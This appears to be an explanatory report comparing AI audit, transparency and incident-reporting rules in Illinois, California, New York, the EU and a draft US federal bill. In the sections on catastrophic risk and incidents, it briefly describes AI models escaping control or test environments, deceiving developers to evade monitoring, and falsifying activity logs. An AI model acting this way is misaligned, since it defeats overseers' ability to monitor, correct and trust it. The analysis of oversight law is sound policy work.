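# AI audit requirements in standards and law: where they agree and where they differ

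## What an AI audit is and how it entered the law

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI model, an AI system or the company behind it against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Legislators began to require such audits in 2021. New York City requires one for software that helps employers decide whom to hire, the European Union requires one for the largest online platforms, and Illinois will require one from 2028 for companies that train the most powerful AI models. The auditor's work varies widely between laws. An auditor of a hiring tool calculates how often it selects people of each sex and race, while an auditor in Illinois will read a developer's internal records to check whether the developer followed its published safety plan.

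The case for using outside assessors is that a company checking itself has reasons to be lenient. Outsiders also bring a wider range of expertise, according to *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights group. But CDT warns that nobody yet knows how to assess AI systems well. Tests often fail to measure what the assessor intends, and experts agree on little about which risks matter most.

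### The parts of an audit

An audit needs an auditee, criteria, evidence, a conclusion and a reader who relies on that conclusion. The auditee is the company whose system, model or practices the auditor examines. In a financial audit, the most familiar kind, a listed company draws up its yearly accounts under accounting rules, which serve as the criteria. An accounting firm compares the accounts with bank statements, contracts and stock counts, then signs an opinion on whether they give a fair picture. Investors cannot inspect the books, so they rely on the opinion and on the firm's fear of being wrong. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, gives the standard warning about Arthur Andersen, which collapsed because it signed off on the books of the energy company Enron.

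Suppose an AI developer has promised to test every new model before release for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. The promise appears in its frontier AI framework, the published document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the developer is the auditee and the criteria are the act's requirements, which include following the framework. The evidence might be test logs and release dates. The auditor's report must describe whether the developer "substantially complied" and explain any material deviation. The public can read a redacted copy, and two state offices receive one.

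The two examples differ most in who writes the criteria. Accountants apply rules that the company being audited did not write, whereas the developer in Illinois writes much of the standard that its auditor will apply.

Researchers have used the word "audit" far more loosely than either example suggests. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and analysed the 58 that dealt with auditing how AI systems fit together with other components and their surroundings. They compared this literature with three conditions from aircraft certification: the auditor is external and independent, the process is traceable and follows a standard, and the evidence comes from the same level as the possible fault, so a fault of the whole system requires a test of the whole system. The literature fell well short of these conditions. Nearly two-thirds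 of the documents conceptualised or proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one, and the proposals took more than 28 different forms. The team searched its databases in November 2024, so these figures describe research written before Illinois acted and don't show how audits under the new statutes will go.

### Other kinds of checking

An evaluation is a test of what a model or system does. For example, a tester might ask a model several hundred chemistry questions and count the dangerous answers. The score can serve as evidence in an audit only when an auditor compares it with a criterion, such as a developer's promise not to release any model that scores above a certain level.

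In red-teaming, people play the attacker and try to make a system misbehave. If they break through a safeguard, they have proved that it can fail, but finding nothing proves much less, since a more skilled attacker might still succeed. A red team usually produces a list of weaknesses, which an auditor may use, rather than a judgement on whether the company met a standard.

Conformity assessment, which comes from product law, is a check by the provider or an outside body that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. The EU AI Act uses it for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants. Many providers may do the check themselves and sign a declaration, but some systems must be checked by a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated for the purpose. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), a commentary from George Washington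 University's GW Regulatory Studies Center, compares the EU's self-declaration with an American draft bill of June 2026 that would have made outside assessment compulsory, and finds the American version more onerous. That is fair for most systems, though the comparison leaves out the notified bodies.

Certification begins with an audit. A certification body audits an organisation against a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. If the organisation passes, the body issues a certificate that the organisation can show to customers.

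Practitioners also sort reviews by who carries them out. In a first-party review, the company's own staff do the work. In a second-party review, a customer examines a supplier, as when a hospital inspects the maker of a diagnostic tool before buying it. Davis and colleagues point to supplier audits in the medical-device industry, which already has a standard for them. In a third-party audit, an organisation separate from both the auditee and its customers does the work. Even so, in Illinois the developer will choose its third-party auditor and may pay the fee, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

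### Compliance, adequacy and assurance

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a company did what a law or its own policy says. In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether the company's measures are good enough to control the risk. The two reviewers can reach opposite verdicts on the same safety plan and both be right. For example, a developer could promise one easy test a year, run it as promised and pass a compliance audit while leaving a serious danger unaddressed.

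The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to regulate frontier developers nationally, contains both. Section 4 would require a yearly audit of whether a developer had substantially complied with its own framework. Section 5 would also require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems or developers. The IVO would judge whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The IVO would report any weaknesses and recommend corrections at least every six months.

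That is far harder than a compliance audit, in which the auditor can check a promise against records. An IVO would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened and weigh it against benefits that may not exist yet.

Illinois requires the auditor to check whether a developer complies with its own framework. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, meaning the procedures and responsibilities that ensure staff follow the company's rules. An auditor could therefore criticise a company whose safety chief has no power to delay a release. The Illinois General Assembly did not ask the auditor to judge whether the framework is strict enough, and it let developers define their own danger thresholds.

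California's law is harder to classify. The enacted text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Yet the statute defines an IVO by its expertise in assessing the risks of AI, which is the skill an adequacy assessment requires. The Government Operations Agency, the state agency in charge, has to write criteria that fit both definitions.

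A conclusion also comes with a level of assurance, meaning how much confidence it is meant to give. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. To give it, an accountant gathers enough evidence to state outright that the accounts are fair. For limited assurance, the accountant does less, mostly asking questions and comparing figures, and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest a problem. The European Commission requires reasonable assurance in audits of large platforms. The Illinois audit provision specifies neither level. It requires auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", so readers will have to check each report's method section to learn how thorough the audit was.

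### What the auditor examines

An audit may examine a model, a system in use, a management process or a whole company, and a good result for one is weak evidence about the others.

An AI system consists of a model, which is the trained network, and everything around it, including the software that feeds it data, the screen that shows its answers, and the people who act on them. One model may be part of thousands of systems. A language model that answers medical questions well in a laboratory can still give dangerous advice in a clinic whose software hands it the wrong patient's file, and testing the model alone would not reveal that problem. Davis and colleagues compare this to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. They attribute the crashes largely to failures of integration, saying that the maker updated the control software without adequate review and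 that pilots had no training in handling the errors. AI testing, however, focuses heavily on the model. They cite a 2025 count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

An audit of a management process examines how an organisation manages its AI systems, rather than examining the systems directly. For an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the auditor checks whether the organisation has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects mistakes. A company could do all this conscientiously and still release a model that behaves badly.

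The Illinois audit comes closest to an audit of a whole company. It covers every duty in the act's section on frameworks, including the duties to publish a report with each new model, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It does not cover the duty to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, because that duty is in a separate section, except to the extent that the developer's own framework deals with incidents.

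### From New York City to Illinois

New York City passed the first of these laws, Local Law 144, in 2021. It bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, makes very large platforms and search engines pay for a yearly independent audit. It covers the algorithms that rank posts and videos, though it is not an AI law by name. The EU AI Act of 2024 relies on conformity assessment instead.

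California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act did much the same. The law firm Akerman pointed out that neither state had a clear way to verify that a developer followed its own framework. Illinois added one with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It was the first state to require a yearly outside audit of these companies (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the three statutes appear to be deliberately designed as a set, because they share definitions and each adds a new layer of regulation.

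On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, calls that law a first-in-the-nation framework for third-party assessment. Under SB 813 the state will set criteria for IVOs, but developers do not have to hire one. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars anyone not on it from selling or conducting a covered audit, according to the digest on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) page. California is therefore regulating auditors without requiring audits, whereas Illinois requires audits but does not license the people who perform them.

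Congress could override much of this. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill would stop states from imposing new duties of their own on frontier auditing, transparency and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the target. In August, a co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills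 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In late October, the Transparency Coalition still described federal law as yet to come. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

The table compares the regimes. The Illinois start dates come from a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

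| Regime | Status and start date | Auditee | Auditor | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | In force since January 2023; city enforcement began in July 2023 | Employers and employment agencies, through the hiring and promotion tools they use | Independent auditor | Impact ratio: one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force; duties for the first very large platforms began in August 2023 | Very large online platforms and search engines | Independent auditing organisation | Compliance with the act's duties and with codes of conduct the company has joined |
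| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, in stages; high-risk duties originally due from August 2026, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | The provider itself or, for some systems, a notified body | Conformity with legal requirements before sale |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary standard, published December 2023 | Any organisation that makes or uses AI and wants a certificate | Certification body | The organisation's system for managing AI |
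| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Large frontier developers | Third party with relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework; internal controls |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026; IVO criteria due by 1 January 2028; auditor registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | No company has to undergo an audit under SB 813 | Registered AI auditors, some of them state-designated IVOs | Controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law |
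| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced July 2026; not law | Large frontier developers; the very largest also need an IVO | Third party for the yearly audit; licensed IVO for the assessment | Compliance with the developer's framework; adequacy of its risk controls |

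## Which companies, models and harms the rules cover

Lawmakers have mostly used four triggers for audit requirements: the computing power used to train a model, the company's revenue or spending, the number of people who use a service, and the system's purpose. Illinois will require an audit of developers that have trained a very large model and take in more than $500 million a year. New York City requires one of employers that give software enough weight in hiring, regardless of what the software cost to build. Whether a company needs an auditor also depends on how the law defines each trigger.

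### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications used to train a model. It is a rough guide to what the model will be able to do, and the developer can estimate it before training starts, so legislators can use it to set duties that apply before release. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to the law firm briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). They apply it only to foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on broad data, so a specialised weather model would not be covered however much compute it took.

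Engineers estimate the number of operations in pretraining, the first stage of training, as 6 × the number of parameters the model uses at a time × the number of tokens it reads. A parameter is an adjustable number inside the network, and a token is a fragment of text, often a short word. In a forum discussion, backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that some of Anthropic's recent Opus models use about 450 billion parameters at a time and read about 60 tokens for each of those parameters. Those guesses imply 27 trillion tokens and about 7.3 × 10^25 operations, roughly three-quarters of the threshold. Anthropic does not publish the parameter or token counts.

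The statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, counts the compute for both the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material ...". In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and the training process rewards good answers. Under this rule, a developer that uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has a frontier model, even though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

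Developers often use a large model to write training material for a smaller one. SB 53 does not mention the compute the large model uses for this, so it is unclear whether it counts toward the smaller model's total. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the total. SB 53 also does not distinguish between 8-bit operations and 16-bit operations, which are more precise but slower. If two developers ran the same chips for the same number of days, the one using 8-bit operations could exceed the compute threshold while the other stayed below it.

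The rules usually don't cover a company that adapts someone else's model. California defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to exceed the law's threshold. So a hospital group that uses 10^23 operations to adapt a frontier model does not take on the original developer's duties.

The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission and may argue that its model should not be classified this way. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because of its abilities or reach.

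### Powerful models below the line

A fixed threshold for training operations becomes outdated if developers learn to get more out of each operation. The best evidence that this has happened is in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. California's wide definition of training apparently wouldn't put these models over the threshold, since backslashN reports a clarification on Twitter that Anthropic's figure already includes reinforcement learning.

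Anthropic is very probably still covered. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov reads the statement as consistent with the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having passed the threshold. Training one such model makes a company a frontier developer, even if the model is unfinished, because the definition includes anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model. Anthropic's revenue then makes it a large frontier developer.

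The main duties, however, apply model by model. Under SB 53, a large developer must cover its frontier models in its safety framework and publish a transparency report when it releases such a model. It must also report serious incidents involving frontier models, but the statute only encourages it to report incidents involving other models.

Suppose a company trains model A with 2 × 10^26 operations. A year later, using better methods, it trains model B with 8 × 10^25, and B turns out to be better at hacking. The company must assess A for catastrophic risk but has no such duty for B. Because Illinois follows California's definitions closely, an auditor there could find full compliance without looking at B, unless the company had chosen to include B in its framework. In the EU, B would still be well above the threshold. A rival that had trained only models like B would not be a frontier developer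 in any of the three states.

Kaplan's disclosure also shows that outsiders can badly misjudge who is covered. Kaplan says public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Nesov, for example, estimated 3 × 10^26 operations for the Opus 4 models, three times the legal threshold, before revising the guess. A state official who relied on such estimates would have demanded paperwork for models the law doesn't cover, and would have had no easy way to check the developer's denial.

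By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It has to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page sets out the definitions under review. The department can only advise, and legislators removed a provision in an earlier version of the bill that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

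Under the July text of the federal FRONTIER Act from the US House of Representatives, a Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years and would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but could only raise the thresholds. If better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, it would make sense to lower the thresholds, but that would take another act of Congress.

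Kaplan's article is mostly about another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that each lab adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A lab would not cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. As a legal trigger, loss would leave out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, which SB 53's compute count includes. Loss might still appeal to legislators because it reflects what the training achieved, while compute reflects only the effort.

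### Revenue and spending

The three states place heavier duties on large frontier developers, defined as frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All revenue counts, not just revenue from AI. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a technology group cannot avoid these duties by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales.

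In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a revenue threshold of $100 million to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September, according to the committee's later analysis (2025), legislators had raised it to $500 million in response to opponents. They had also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill. The models that Kaplan describes are among those removed.

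In California, a frontier developer with less revenue must still publish a short transparency report for each new frontier model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not need a framework, and without one an auditor has little to check.

Revenue is a poor guide to what a young AI company can build, because a start-up can raise billions, spend the money on chips and train a frontier model before it has sold anything. The FRONTIER Act therefore adds a spending test. A "large" developer is one that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, which would also need an independent verification organisation, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Affiliates count here too, and a company would have to check its position on the first day of every month.

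The table applies both tests to four invented companies, each of which has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

| Company | Revenue last year | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Large under state law? | Status under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established firm with one AI project | $600 million | $1.7 billion | $700 million | Yes | Not large |
| Well-funded start-up | $40 million | $70 million | $3 billion | No | Large |
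| Leading laboratory | $8 billion | $12 billion | $15 billion | Yes | Very large |
| Research company with no products | $0 | $0 | $5 billion | No | Not large |

The federal bill would cover the start-up that the state laws don't, but not the established firm. Neither the bill nor the state laws would cover the research company, although it has spent more on AI than the start-up has. Congress could close that gap by covering any company that meets the spending test. The same sponsors released an earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that made revenue a requirement instead. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), that draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, whereas the states apply a revenue test only to large frontier developers.

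### Users and uses

The EU's Digital Services Act classifies services by how many people use them, not by how their software was built. An online platform or search engine is "very large" if it averages at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Companies publish their own user figures every six months, and the European Commission then designates the services that qualify.

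Companies have disputed how users are counted. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own goods alongside those of outside merchants. It argued that only people who saw the outside merchants' offers should count, which would have given it about 30 million users. In September 2025 the EU's General Court held that all 83 million users counted because Zalando could not tell which of them had seen those offers. The type of service also matters. A chatbot with 100 million European users falls under the audit duty only if the Commission treats it, or a part of it such as its web search, as a platform or search engine.

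A trigger based on use can cover even a tiny company. The EU AI Act lists eight areas in which AI systems may be high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, also counts as high-risk. There is no minimum revenue or compute, so a three-person firm that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider of a high-risk system.

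The same firm could fall outside the rules if its software did only a minor job. The act exempts a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. Software that sorts applications by date would probably qualify, but a system that builds profiles of individuals never does. The provider itself decides whether the exemption applies and must record its reasons.

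New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, covers tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion that people reached on other grounds.

Employers can therefore easily avoid an audit by giving the score no more weight than other factors. For example, two employers might buy the same ranking software. One tells its recruiters to give the score 40% of the weight and the interview and work sample 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other weights all three equally and does not need one, although the score may still decide who gets the job. An outsider cannot easily tell the two apart, because the difference is in internal instructions that recruiters may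 not follow. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites the New York law as one that seems to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

### The harms that count

Once a company is covered, the law also limits which dangers matter. In the frontier laws, the danger is catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

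- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude harm spread across separate events. If 60 vulnerable people killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged each of them in a separate conversation, the deaths would exceed the number in the definition but would hardly be one incident. The definition would also not cover a model that helped thousands of landlords turn away tenants of one race. The Great American AI Act omitted the single-incident condition, and the FRONTIER Act restored it. The July bill widens other parts of the definition by adding cyber weapons to the list of weapons and replacing "expert-level"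 help with help that is not publicly available. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan released an update in November 2026. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the update adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains a more powerful successor without people. It also describes the update as setting a "federal floor", which normally means a minimum that states may exceed.

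Hiring law covers harms as small as one unfair rejection. New York's audit checks for patterns in these rejections by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability. The EU's laws cover a much wider range of harms. Providers of high-risk systems must consider health, safety and fundamental rights, and the largest platforms must assess effects on elections, public health, children and mental well-being.

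Chatbot laws deal with harm to the user. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, applies to "companion" chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user. Operators must have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and must remind children that they are talking to a machine. An earlier version would also have required regular outside audits, but legislators removed this before the final vote. In Washington, the Future of Privacy Forum counted five major chatbot bills by mid-2026.

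Audits of automated decisions have had a similar history in California. AB 1018 was written to require checks for discrimination in software that makes or shapes important decisions about people, such as those on jobs and housing. It passed the Assembly in 2025 but stalled in the Senate that September, and its sponsors carried it over to 2026. On 1 July 2026 the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of SB 813 that California had enacted none of the independent audit requirements proposed in several bills.

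### The dispute over breadth

CDT fears that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. A developer could pass an audit for catastrophic risk and advertise the result, and customers might take it as proof that the product is safe for a depressed teenager, which the frontier laws give the auditor no reason to check.

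Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues propose a wider scope in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They would have auditors examine four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour by the AI system; information security failures, such as the theft of a model or of users' data; and social effects of widespread use, such as emotional dependence. Information security matters even for a company that has never released a dangerous product, because someone could steal an unreleased model from its servers.

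They also want auditors to look at the company as a whole rather than one model at a time. A model-by-model audit suits a product that stays the same after release, but AI developers update their models constantly, use unreleased ones internally and rely on the same security team for all of them. Kaplan's figures strengthen the case, since a company-wide audit would include model B in the example above without anyone counting its operations. Such an audit still needs a rule for choosing companies, and the FRONTIER Act's spending test is a better candidate than compute because an auditor can find spending in the accounts.

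An audit of a developer's whole company could miss harms that come from how others use its models. If an employer misuses a general-purpose model to reject older applicants, the developer's records may contain no trace of it. For that kind of harm, the EU and New York City are right to base their rules' coverage on how a system is used.

Those who favour narrow laws worry about cost and small firms. SB 53's opening findings describe tracking the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but also acknowledge that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the clear scope that the compute and revenue thresholds create. It argues that a law should first gather information because the field still lacks agreed standards on dangerous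 behaviour, but acknowledges that the definition of a frontier model needs work.

Competent auditors are also scarce. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, says that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. A small profession might manage to audit a handful of frontier developers, but a duty covering every employer, bank and hospital that uses AI would either have to wait years for qualified auditors or create a market for low-quality certificates.

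Existing laws reflect that constraint. The EU AI Act and New York's hiring law can reach small firms, but the EU act relies mostly on self-checks and New York's law on a simple calculation. Illinois requires a fuller audit, but only from a few companies. At present nobody could carry out a thorough outside audit of every company, though a law requiring one would be the most protective on paper.

Industry has moved towards compulsory testing, though for a narrow range of harms. In a June 2026 essay that the Assembly committee quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing of models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Amodei's passage doesn't specify the threshold. If legislators chose the familiar 10^26 operations, most of the Claude models Anthropic released this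 year would not have to be tested.

California may go much further. In November 2026 a report by the state's Government Operations Agency recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents these as next steps after a series of incidents in which models escaped their test environments. The Legislature would have to decide whether "all" includes very small companies, such as those with three people.

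## What frontier developers must publish and report

California, New York and Illinois require developers large enough to meet their thresholds to publicly explain their safety practices and report certain events to the state. The three statutes follow the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI closely resembles them. All four texts call for a safety framework, a report with each new model and prompt notice of serious incidents. They differ more on internal use, whistleblowers and outside testing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls such rules an "emerging global baseline".

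California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, in an amended version that the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois act takes effect the same day, but it does not require large developers to have a framework until 1 January 2028, when the audit duty also begins.

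The EU code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies that have signed it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the EU AI Act and show in some other way that it does.

### The safety framework

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework covering ten topics, according to the text on AGORA. The developer must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews both before releasing a model. The framework must also cover the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), incident response, internal governance and the risks of using the developer's own models in-house.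 The remaining three topics are outside standards, third-party assessment and updates to the framework.

Illinois copied California's list of topics almost word for word, but New York changed the wording. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. On the theft of model weights, for example, a paragraph about limiting staff access might be enough in California, but a New York official could reasonably ask which staff have access and who checks. How much detail New York will require won't be clear until the law is in force.

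None of the three states specifies where a danger threshold should lie. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, leaves companies less discretion. For each of four dangers (weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), a signatory must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier higher than the model has reached. The signatory must also say what safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it may not go ahead with the model until it has made the risk acceptable. SB 53 has no such rule. Under that law, releasing a dangerous model is illegal only if the developer's own framework said it wouldn't release one.

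The states require developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and, after a material change, to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The statutes don't prevent a developer from weakening its framework. Suppose a company promises not to release any model that scores above 70 on a test of hacking skill, and its next model scores 74. It could raise the limit to 80, release the model, and publish the new limit with its reasons three weeks later. Until then, the public would be reading a framework that no longer applied. An auditor would have to establish which version was in force on the release date.

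### The report with each model

In the three states, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A smaller frontier developer's report needs little more than basic product information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card, which many developers already publish with a new model, meets the requirement if it contains all this information.

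The Illinois General Assembly added a requirement that the summaries be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". The act doesn't prescribe any fields, so two companies can publish machine-readable files about different tests. If every developer used the same fields, a researcher could load all the results into one table and compare them.

Under the EU code, companies report mainly to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. By the time a model goes on the market, the company must send the office a far longer document, called a Model Report. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples matter because a low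 score on a biology test might reflect limited knowledge, refusals, or a software fault that cut answers short. For its most capable models, the company must generally update the report every six months.

The European code gives the regulator much more than California's law does, but the public may get less. A signatory has to publish only a summarised version of its framework and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

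The American state laws let a developer redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. It does not have to ask an official before redacting, and SB 53 does not require it to send the state an unredacted copy. The AI Office, by contrast, receives the full framework and a Model Report redacted only where national security law requires.

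### Incidents

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It can be any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

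Only the last can occur before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California under this definition until someone was hurt. The developer also would not normally have to report a model that broke into another company's database, unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way the definition describes or the damage was enormous. The EU code covers both cases as serious cybersecurity breaches and gives developers five days to report them.

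The deadlines for a first report also differ.

| Text | Deadline | When the clock starts | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
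| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | The developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| EU code | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

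All three states also require developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The report goes to whichever authority can act on it, such as the police. The code has no 24-hour deadline.

When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose a developer finds strong signs on 1 March that a model has falsified its activity logs to hide what it was doing, and confirms this on 8 March. If the incident qualifies, the report would be due by 4 March in New York and Illinois. In California, the developer could argue that it "discovered" the incident only on 8 March, which would make the report due by 23 March.

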